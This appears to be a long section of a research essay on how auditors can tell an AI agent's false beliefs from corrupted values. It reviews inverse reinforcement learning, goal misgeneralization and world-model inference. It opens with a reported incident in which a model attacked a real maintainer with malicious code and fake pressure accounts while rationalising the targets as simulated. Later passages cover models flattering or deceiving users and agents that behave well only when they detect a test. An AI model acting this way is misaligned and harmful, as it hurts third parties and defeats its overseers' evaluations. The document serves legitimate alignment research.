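AISI had a chance to try the facts test on a real case. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who were not part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It called its targets "personas", which suggested that it thought they were simulated characters.

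Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Models on long tasks periodically replace their transcript with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it about the situation. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued attacking in every sample they observed.

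If Mythos 5 was acting on the belief it stated, it resembles the log-averse agent, which knows the facts and acts badly anyway. The model could state the facts when asked, which is stronger evidence than a record of its actions alone, but it may not have been acting on them. In one attack, it described the set-up in its reasoning as "presumably staged" while also noting that one of the users involved was real. The researchers ran the experiments in a simulation, so a model that privately doubted the edited summary would have been right.

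The reasoning also suggests a fault that the two-agent comparison leaves out. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may not have considered the relevant fact when choosing, whatever it believed and wanted.

When Mythos 5 did argue that the maintainer was simulated, it often argued badly. It found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The file was about equally likely to be there whether or not the maintainer was simulated, so by the updating proof it should have barely changed the odds. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer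 was simulated. Random errors would have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion. The researchers think the model engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that its pursuit of the task shaped what it concluded about the world. If so, its values partly caused its false belief, and correcting the belief with one more fact would not remove that cause.

Some false beliefs about being in a simulation start out reasonable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, in the incidents whose diagnosis Anthropic revised, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation. The reference agent would have believed this at first too, because its evidence supported it. The belief became corrupted only as signs of the real internet accumulated and the models gave them too little weight.

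The newest model in AISI's comparison, Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this improvement may come partly from the model's greater awareness that it might be in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether such awareness or better training explains why newer models behaved better. The experiment can't settle this, since both explanations predict good behaviour in a test. AISI advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation. This is a sensible precaution because models in real incidents have wrongly believed they were in simulations, but it will sometimes lead evaluators to judge an agent misaligned when it had correctly recognised a simulation.

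### False beliefs that confirm themselves

An agent may also update correctly on everything it sees and still never lose a false belief, because its own actions determine what it sees. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to explain why models flatter and deceive users.

Their agent has a limited set of hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. It adopts the hypothesis that best fits the data its actions have produced and takes the action that looks best under that hypothesis. The set of hypotheses is *misspecified* if even the best one is wrong. A set of actions is self-justifying if each action in it is optimal under a belief that fits the data from some mixture of actions in the set. An action is *Berk-Nash rationalisable* if it belongs to a self-justifying set, and it is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it forms a self-justifying set on its own. The economists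 Esponda and Pouzo, who developed the concept, proved that under certain conditions a Bayesian learner can only settle into or keep returning to rationalisable actions.

In the paper's model of sycophancy, an agent can agree with a mistaken user or correct the user honestly, and it wants approval. Agreement wins approval with probability p_S and honesty with probability p_H. The agent can't represent these as two separate numbers. It assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty must win it with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees in a share π of cases, the best-fitting value is

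θ* = π · p_S + (1 − π) · (1 − p_H)

and it prefers to agree whenever θ* is above ½.

Suppose agreement wins approval 60% of the time and honesty 90%. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval and infers that honesty would get only 40%, so it keeps agreeing and never finds out otherwise. An agent that is always honest sees 90% approval, infers that agreement would get 10%, and stays honest. An agent that mixes the two will infer that agreement works better only if it agrees more than 80% of the time.

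| Approval for agreeing | Approval for honesty | What the misspecified agent does | What a fully informed agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above ½ | Below ½ | Agrees | Agrees |
| Below ½ | Above ½ | Is honest | Is honest |
| Above ½ | Above ½ | Settles on either, depending on its history | Whichever wins more approval |
| Below ½ | Below ½ | Switches back and forth | Whichever wins more approval |

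Honesty is the only rationalisable action when p_H is above ½ and p_S is below ½. Rewarding honesty more than agreement is enough to ensure this for a fully informed agent, but not for this one.

In the paper's model of deception, the limit is on what the agent can believe about risk. Honesty is worth 10, successful deception 100 and getting caught −100, so deception is the better choice only if the chance of getting caught is below 0.45. An agent that can't believe the chance is above 0.1 will keep deceiving however often it gets caught. Similarly, a logging agent that could not believe the probability of a fault was below 0.7 would still expect +1 from disabling the process after any number of clean health reports.

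Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models, including Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano. The models made 50 choices in a row with their ten most recent results in view. In the sycophancy game, they were mostly honest when honesty was the only stable outcome in theory, varied widely from run to run when both answers won approval, and switched answers most often when neither did. In the deception game, the researchers used a system prompt to set the models' beliefs. Models prompted to be overconfident deceived almost every time, even as the true chance of getting caught approached certainty, while those prompted to be pessimistic almost never deceived, even when there was no risk.

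The deception result is weaker than it looks, because a model that ignores its losses after a prompt tells it the risk is tiny may simply be following the prompt. The experiment also didn't change the models' weights, so it doesn't show that training produces such fixed beliefs. The choices don't reveal a belief either, because an agent that knew it had a 90% chance of getting caught would deceive just as persistently if it assigned getting caught any value above 0.

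The paper's own formula implies that the size of the penalty affects deception, although the paper claims that the agent's range of beliefs governs it instead. The break-even risk depends on the payoffs. Raising the loss from getting caught from 100 to more than 800 would bring that risk below 0.1, so even the overconfident agent would learn to stop.

The sycophancy model explains more persuasively how a false belief can last, but its agent values only approval. Developers who want a truthful agent would already call that a corrupted value. Even a fully informed agent of this kind flatters users when agreement wins more approval than honesty, so the false belief explains flattery only in cases where honesty would have won more approval.

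An auditor needs to consider which facts to show an agent. The sycophantic agent has plenty of evidence about agreement and none about honesty, so showing it more of its own history won't make it switch to honest answers. It would switch if three of its last ten results came from honest answers with typical approval, because θ* would then fall to 0.45. No record of failures can move the overconfident agent past 0.1, so its developers would have to retrain it even though its fault is a false belief.

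## Inferring goals, beliefs and planning errors from sequences of actions

Most AI agents work in many steps, and each action changes what they can do next. A coding agent might block incoming traffic, edit a configuration file and restart the logging process before it reports back. A record of these actions gives an auditor much more evidence than a single choice, but it is also harder to interpret, because the agent may have wanted a step for its own sake or only for what it led to. The agent may also have had the right beliefs and values but planned badly.

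### Many rewards for one policy

Researchers usually model such an agent with a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some situation, takes an action and moves to a new situation. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of moving to each new situation, given the old situation and the action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to maximise the total. Later rewards usually count for less, because they are multiplied by a *discount factor* below 1 for each step of delay. A *policy* specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation.

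*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out the reward function behind a given policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell identified a key difficulty, *degeneracy*, which is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a constant reward makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This criterion helps an investigator choose among the candidate reward functions, but it adds no evidence about what the agent wants.

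Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains when an agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones according to a known formula. How often the agent chooses each action shows how much better one action is than another. But two kinds of change to the reward function leave the agent's policy the same, so even an observer with unlimited data could not tell whether they had been made.

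*Potential shaping* changes an agent's rewards without changing which plans are best. Suppose an agent blocks traffic and then restarts the process, and only the restart earns a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, add 4.5 to the reward for every step that ends with traffic blocked and subtract 5 for every step that begins that way. The agent gains 4.5 for blocking traffic and loses 5 one step later. That loss is discounted to 4.5, so the two cancel and every plan is worth the same as before. An auditor therefore can't tell from the policy whether the agent is rewarded for blocking traffic itself.

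The other is *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping their average the same. If the process is faulty one time in five, disabling it is worth −14 to the reference agent. A reward of −70 for removing a faulty process and 0 for losing a working log also averages −14. An agent with those rewards would be averse to removing faulty processes and indifferent to losing working logs, but it would behave the same way as the reference agent. An investigator could tell the two apart using Savage's acts, which allow the result in one state to be changed without changing the result in the other. This isn't possible in a fixed environment, where disabling the process always has the same possible results with the same probabilities.

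The difference appears when the dynamics change. If the process becomes faulty four times in five, disabling it is worth +4 with the developers' values and −56 with the alternative. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment can give any value to an action whose dynamics differ in another. An auditor who learned from data that disabling was worth −14 in one environment and +4 in the other could solve for the values +10 and −20, much as in the sandbox with a stipulated chance of a fault.

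*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives conditions under which policies from two environments are enough to determine an agent's rewards up to an added constant. With 100 situations and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. A single policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The remaining 100 numbers correspond to the long-run value of being in each situation, and an investigator can choose any values for them and still find a reward function that fits the policy. A second policy can supply the missing information if it comes from an agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor or sufficiently different dynamics.

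This works because a policy depends on both the immediate reward and what comes later, and changing what comes later helps separate the two. An agent that blocks traffic only to restart the process has no reason to block it when the session is about to end. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour before a known deadline can also identify the rewards. For this to work, the rewards must stay the same over time, the investigator must know what each final situation is worth to the agent, and the agent's actions must lead to varied enough situations. An auditor could easily impose a deadline on a coding agent by limiting its number of steps.

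If the environments are too similar, however, small errors in the estimated policy become large errors in the inferred rewards. Cao and colleagues also assign rewards to actions rather than to their results, and assume that these rewards stay the same when the dynamics change. The expected reward for disabling the process does change, so an auditor would have to assign separate rewards to the situations "faulty process removed" and "working log lost".

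### When the agent is wrong about how the world works

All these methods assume that the agent plans with the true dynamics. Suppose an auditor applies one to the misinformed agent, which puts the chance of a fault at 0.8 when the real rate is 0.2. The agent acts as though disabling the process is worth +4, so the auditor infers rewards a (if there is a fault) and b (if there isn't) that satisfy 0.2 × a + 0.8 × b = 4. The reweighted agent's rewards of +40 and −5 fit this equation but the developers' +10 and −20 don't, so the auditor would mistake a corrupted belief for a corrupted value.

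An investigator could treat the beliefs as unknown too. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring a goal and a history of beliefs together, based on how likely an agent with that goal and those beliefs would be to take the observed actions. The paper then assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, which rules out false beliefs.

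Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, allow for false beliefs by assuming that people who act badly may be acting almost optimally given a mistaken idea of what their actions do. People first carry out tasks whose rewards the researchers know, and an algorithm searches for beliefs about the effects of actions that would make their behaviour sensible. The researchers then use those inferred beliefs to work out what the same people want in new tasks.

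The first stage needs several tasks with different goals. With only one task, the algorithm could infer that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. Using several tasks rules this out, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's actions in all of them. Suppose a coding agent runs a command that deletes a log. It may want the log gone, or it may think the command only compresses the file. To tell these apart, an auditor could ask it to delete one log and compress another.

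| | Asked to delete a log | Asked to compress a log |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the command and follows instructions | Runs it | Avoids it |
| Thinks the command compresses, and follows instructions | Avoids it | Runs it |
| Understands the command and wants logs gone | Runs it | Runs it |

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users programmed with known false beliefs. It recovered those beliefs more accurately as the number of tasks grew, and a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm could then infer accurate rewards. An algorithm that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach.

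Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm inferred that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. The researchers used this inference to replace each player's action with one whose real effect matched what the player seemed to expect. Players then crashed less and landed successfully more often. This is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but nobody could check them against what the players thought. As Reddy and colleagues point out, players might understand the game and still plan with a simpler model because planning with the right one is too hard.

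The need for known rewards is a bigger problem for an auditor. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm can in principle work without them, but that it then usually struggles to learn the correct beliefs. In the example with the command, the auditor has to assume that an agent that follows instructions has adopted the goal of each task. An agent with corrupted values may not have. If it wanted to keep the log it was told to delete, it would avoid the command in that task, and the auditor might conclude that the agent misunderstood it.

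### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent chooses well or makes mistakes in a known pattern. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which is anything that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and faults, including forgetfulness, shortsightedness and false beliefs. An investigator sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

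Any reward function at all will fit, given the right planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three especially simple divisions.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do exactly what it does |
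| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do anything else, and always fails |

An investigator can also take any plausible division of behaviour into values and planning, and reverse both. The reference agent leaves the logging process alone because disabling it is worth −14. An agent with the opposite values would consider disabling it worth +14, but would also leave it alone if its planner always picked the worst option by those values.

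More data can't rule these out, because the argument already gives the investigator the agent's complete policy. The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and argue as follows:

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy. A description of the pair is therefore almost a description of the policy, and can't be much shorter than the shortest one.
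2. Given the policy, a few extra lines of code are enough to construct any of the three pairs in the table.
3. Those three pairs are therefore about as short as any pair that fits the policy can be.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic division of a human policy would be longer, because it would have to specify each bias in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect for wine. They offer this part as a conjecture, and support it by noting that people disagree about what counts as irrational. If the conjecture is false, a realistic division might be about as short as the three in the table, and choosing the simplest division still wouldn't single it out.

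Some critics proposed other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length may penalise the planner that picks the highest reward, since it might have to run the whole policy once for every available action, but it wouldn't penalise the planner that ignores the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, because each of the three pairs puts nearly all its complexity on one side. Requiring the two sides to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an investigator could then use one of them in half of the situations and another in the rest. This requirement also doesn't rule out reversing the signs, which barely changes either side's complexity.

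A more serious gap is that the argument depends on the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic division is very short, and Armstrong and Mindermann can exclude this only by requiring a "reasonable" language. But the designer would already need to know the realistic division.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these *normative assumptions*, and observation alone can't supply them. An auditor might assume, for example, that an agent does not reliably choose what it considers worst. Few people would object to this assumption, which rules out the reversed signs but doesn't determine how often an agent overlooks a step.

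Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker in which beliefs matter too. Alice has a full house and calls. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. If Alice wants money, she presumably judged his hand from the odds, but if she is attracted to Bob and wants him to win, she presumably judged it from his confidence. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would help distinguish these explanations, just as certainty about the process identifies the log-averse agent. But this also assumes that Alice acts in a way that gets her what she wants.

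The earlier tests also assume that the agent didn't blunder. Disabling a process it knows is working shows a corrupted value only if the agent didn't do so by mistake. When the agent has two options and needs only a single command, a blunder is unlikely if it makes the same choice several times. In a task with fifty steps, the agent might have disabled the process to restart it and then lost track. Auditors therefore have a reason to end a long investigation with a short test, in which the agent starts just before the harmful act and has little left to plan.

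### The agent that ran past the coin

Developers know what reward they used to train an AI agent, whereas nobody has this information about Alice. But the agent may not want whatever earned that reward, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dealing competently with the obstacles.

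Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. Their formal definition infers a reward from the agent's behaviour and has no separate term for its beliefs. But they also write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place, which sounds more like a false belief. There are at least three possible explanations:

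- **Direction.** The agent wants to go right and has no interest in the coin.
- **Expectation.** It wants the coin and expects to find it at the right-hand end, but would recognise it anywhere.
- **Recognition.** It wants the coin but recognises it only at the right-hand end.

Running past a coin in plain view counts against the explanation that the agent merely expected the coin to be at the right-hand wall. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and found that their agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent reached the wall and kept jumping against it, although the coin was visible behind the agent. An agent that had merely expected the coin at the wall should have turned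 back.

None of this shows whether the agent just wants to go right, or wants coins but recognises them only in the usual place. To test this, an auditor could build a forked level with two right-hand ends and a coin at only one of them. An agent that wants coins and recognises them in the usual place should take the branch with the coin, whereas an agent that only wants to go right has no reason to prefer it. The auditor would have to switch the coin between the branches many times and make sure it was visible from the fork.

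The agent may not have a single goal. Langosco and colleagues tested whether it was heading for a wall instead, and found more support for "move right". But the network had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward, and they had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned a direction and the critic a location, so "it wants to go right" describes only the actor.

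In another of their games, keys open chests and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It might value keys for themselves, or it might still be acting as though keys were scarce. A belief that keys are scarce would explain why the agent collects one key for each chest, but not why it goes after more once it has enough, unless it has also lost track of how many it holds.

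More varied training can fix the CoinRun problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed it anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find it anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, used a proprietary algorithm to propose two possible reward functions, and a person chose between them. After further training with the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

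These repairs don't show what was wrong, because levels with the coin in new places could teach an agent either to recognise the coin there or to want it. The diagnosis makes little practical difference for a CoinRun agent, since nobody can tell it where the coin is and developers would have to retrain it either way. But developers can tell a language model the relevant facts, and may need to know whether that would be enough to correct its behaviour.

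### Simulated agents with known profiles

Nobody knows what goals the CoinRun agents had, so explanations of their behaviour can't be checked against them. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule avoided this problem by assigning motivations and beliefs in advance. They instructed Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, to play 36 characters in a text-based dungeon. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine "belief systems". The characters explored a grid of 100 rooms, where they could take or leave treasure and faced moral choices, such as how to respond to a corrupt officer who offered them power.

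The main phase produced 17,400 games. After filtering, Starace and Soule kept 10,338, with about 1.2 million recorded steps, and trained neural networks to identify each character's motivation and belief system from these records. The networks identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best network identified the belief system 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Its accuracy was highest for evil characters, averaging 43.0%, and was 30.5% for good ones. The researchers suggest that exploiting others is distinctive, while a character may help someone out of kindness, duty or calculation.

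The exact figure for belief systems seems to depend on how the researchers processed the data. *Which Truths to Tell* (Starace, 2026), a dissertation describing the same experiment with 17,411 games, gives 49%.

The experiment's belief systems are the moral alignments of the game Dungeons & Dragons, which run from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". These are closer to values than to probabilities, so the experiment compares two kinds of value. No character had a false belief of the kind that the misinformed agent has. The result therefore doesn't show that behaviour reveals an agent's values more readily than its beliefs.

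The labels are also questionable. The data include only games in which the character's choices scored at least 0.7 for consistency with its profile, but one of the paper's examples of consistent behaviour, which scored 0.9, is a chaotic evil character reporting an abusive warden to the authorities. Starace and Soule think that the model's safety training probably contributes to such choices. If the characters didn't reliably act out their alignments, the low accuracy is partly due to unreliable labels. The networks also received the questions that characters asked, as well as their actions. A question such as "Can I tell what that scepter is worth from here?" makes it easy to identify a character who seeks wealth.

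An auditor would face a harder task. Starace and Soule trained their networks on thousands of games labelled with the correct profile, and nobody has such examples for the hidden values of a real agent. The characters also had no reason to hide their profiles. The paper comes closest to an auditor's position when it tests the same networks, without further training, on games played by other models.

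| Model playing the characters | Belief system identified | Motivation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used in training) | 34.0% | about 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4% | 64% |

According to a blind judge, Llama 3.3-70B played its characters as coherently and faithfully as the other models did. But the network classified 99% of Llama's games as lawful good, so an auditor who relied on the network would have cleared almost every evil character Llama played.

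## Predicting behaviour in new situations without knowing the cause

A company that runs a coding agent may care less about why the agent disabled the logging process than about what it will do next week. An auditor can make many such forecasts without knowing whether the agent is misinformed or reweighted, because both kinds of agent make the same choices among all acts whose outcomes depend only on whether the process is faulty. They continue to do so after reading the same evidence.

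Outside those options, the forecasts differ. If the company moves the agent to new machines and the agent accepts that one process in five there is faulty, only the reweighted agent will disable the process, as in the sandbox where the probability was stipulated. To predict this choice, the auditor needs either the diagnosis or other information that limits what the agent could believe and want.

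### Recovering beliefs when the goals are known

If an auditor knows an agent's goals, the agent's behaviour can reveal its *world model*, roughly its picture of how the world responds to its actions. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term is still ambiguous, and even a policy can count as implicitly containing such a model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the term narrowly, for an estimate of the environment's dynamics. Their method infers the dynamics from a policy and a goal, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a policy and the dynamics to infer a goal.

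The agent takes goals as instructions. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely a restart is to repair a faulty process. The auditor asks the agent to try ten restarts and lets it choose in advance whether success means that at most r of them work or that more than r do. When r is 0, "more than r" is the obvious choice. As the auditor raises r, the agent eventually switches to "at most r". If the true chance of a repair is 0.7, the probability of "more than 6" is 0.65 and that of "more than 7" is only 0.38, so a perfect agent switches at 7. From that switch, the auditor can infer that the chance is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 restarts, the range narrows to between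 0.694 and 0.704.

For an imperfect agent, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.7 and n = 100, this is 0.07 for an agent that succeeds 90% as often as the best possible one, and 0.09 for an agent that succeeds half as often. An agent that pursues only immediate results reveals nothing about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the method recovered the dynamics with a low average error.

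The theorem recovers the true dynamics because it assumes that the agent is competent. It therefore implies that an agent that performs well on many long tasks can't be badly wrong about the dynamics those tasks depend on. An auditor who suspects a false belief needs a different version, which Richens and colleagues also provide. This version assumes only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, and the same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

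An agent's choices alone don't reveal both its beliefs and its values, so the auditor relies on a known goal to supply the values. The agent either succeeds or fails, so if it has adopted the goal, it values both ways of succeeding equally and picks the likelier one. Now suppose an agent gives each restart a 0.5 chance of working, but privately values success through many repairs twice as much as success through few. With ten restarts it switches at 6 rather than 5, and the auditor infers a chance between 0.55 and 0.65. With 100 restarts the same preference moves the estimate only to about 0.52, because a small shift in the switching point, as a share of the restarts, makes one result much likelier than the other. More restarts therefore reduce the error from a mild bias in values, but they don't help if the agent ignores the goal altogether, or if the question is about a single event, such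 as whether the process was faulty last week.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) keep the goal fixed and vary the environment instead. They assume that the investigator knows the agent's utility function and that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment. The investigator leaves the environment alone with probability q and otherwise forces it into a known condition. The agent knows this, and the value of q at which it changes its decision shows what it expects in the untouched environment.

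In the logging case, an auditor could leave the process alone with probability q and otherwise make sure it works. Assuming the developers' values, an agent that switches at q must value disabling the untouched process at 20 × (1 − q) / q. The table shows the result of this formula for the two earlier agents and for an *overeager agent*, which correctly puts the chance of a fault at 0.2 but has values of +20 and −4.

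| | Actual belief in a fault | Switches at q = | Belief inferred from the developers' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed agent | 0.8 | 5/6 | 0.8 |
| Overeager agent | 0.2 | 5/6 | 0.8 |
| Reweighted agent | 0.2 | 5/9 | 1.2 |

The method works for the misinformed agent because the auditor has its values right. For the reweighted agent, it gives an impossible probability, which should warn the auditor that the assumed values are wrong. There is no such warning for the overeager agent, so the auditor would have to check its values separately, for example by stipulating the chance of a fault. The overeager agent would then switch at 1/6, while an agent with the developers' values would switch at 2/3.

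Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of this kind, an agent's best decisions under enough interventions determine a full *causal model*, which describes how each variable that matters to the utility depends on the others. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. But the result requires the agent to decide well under interventions on every relevant variable, which is far more than an auditor could usually test.

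### Bounds on what an agent will do

An auditor with data from only one environment can't recover the whole model, but may still be able to rule out some future decisions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out when. Their auditor sees the agent's inputs, decisions and results, and has enough data to know how often each result follows each decision. They make three assumptions:

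- **World model.** The agent behaves as though a causal model guides its decisions. This need not describe its internal workings.
- **Grounding.** In the environment that the auditor has observed, the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct.
- **Optimality.** The agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model, and the auditor's data include that utility, on a scale from 0 to 1.

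Someone then forces a variable in the environment to a particular value, and the agent knows about the change. Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* if the auditor can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the auditor can rule out all but one.

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to maximise recoveries. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, and 40% of the patients in the data have the level that a second drug would produce. The AI will now treat patients who all take that drug. The auditor knows how the 40% responded to each treatment, but not how the other 60% would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match all the data but differ on how that 60% would respond.

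| | Recovery rate in the data | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model | Possible range with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The auditor cannot tell from the data which model the AI has.

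The ranges in the last column come from assuming the worst and the best about the unobserved 60%. Let P(z) be the share of patients who already have the relevant blood pressure, and P(z, recovery) the share who have it and recover under a given treatment. The expected recovery rate with the drug then lies between

P(z, recovery) and P(z, recovery) + 1 − P(z)

For treatment 1, this is between 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. If the AI also sees inputs such as a patient's age, the formula has to allow for how the drug might change those inputs.

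The auditor can rule out treatment 0 only if the lowest figure for treatment 1 is above the highest figure for treatment 0. Here the difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. To rule out treatment 1, the lowest figure for treatment 0 must be above the highest figure for treatment 1, and that difference is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both differences are negative, so the auditor can't rule out either treatment.

Each range is 1 − P(z) wide, so the bounds can never exclude a treatment if half or fewer of the observed patients already had the new condition. If 60% had it, the bounds could exclude a treatment only if the other treatment's recovery rate among those patients was at least 67 percentage points higher. If 90% had it, a lead of just over 11 points would be enough. The bounds are therefore most useful when most of the agent's observed cases already match the new environment.

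Bellot and colleagues also calculate results for an auditor who knows less. In each case below, the auditor could rule out a treatment only if one of the figures were positive.

| What the auditor assumes | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold, and every patient takes the drug | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The AI's beliefs about the observed environment may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
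| The AI has its own idea of recovery, which covers at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI's goal may have nothing to do with recovery | −1 | −1 |
| No drug, but 90% of new patients have the relevant blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something will change blood pressure, but the auditor doesn't know how | −1 | −1 |

A figure of −1 is the lowest possible, so in those rows the auditor learns nothing from the data. Data from more environments narrow the bounds, as does knowing that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery.

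The basic theorem needs no diagnosis because it assumes that neither kind of corruption is present in the observed environment. The grounding assumption rules out a misinformed agent, and the assumption that the auditor knows the utility rules out a reweighted one. Only the agent's beliefs about the new environment remain unknown. The relaxed versions allow small corruptions of either kind but give wider bounds, and an auditor who suspects a serious corruption can't rely on them.

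The auditor may be able to predict a decision without knowing what the agent believes about its effects. In the medical example, an AI that picks treatment 1 might believe that its choice harms nobody, or that it harms up to 40% of patients (those who would have recovered only with treatment 0). The difference matters if the auditor later has to decide whether the AI knowingly caused harm.

### Agents that recognise a test

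Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent pursues the same goal in the old environment and the new one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers agents that might behave well only when they see signs of a test. The argument has three premises:

1. Evaluators observe the agent in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on signs of being tested.
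3. Two of the possible agents behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently in others.

The two agents therefore produce any given set of test results with the same probability. No rule for interpreting those results can tell the agents apart, so the tests can't show that the agent is the aligned one.

The proof depends almost entirely on the third premise, which already includes the two agents that the tests can't separate. It doesn't need the second premise, since an agent that disables logs only on machines with a name no tester has tried would satisfy the other two without recognising tests. Santos-Grueiro later restates the premises without the third, but the result then depends on the set of possible agents being varied enough to include such a pair.

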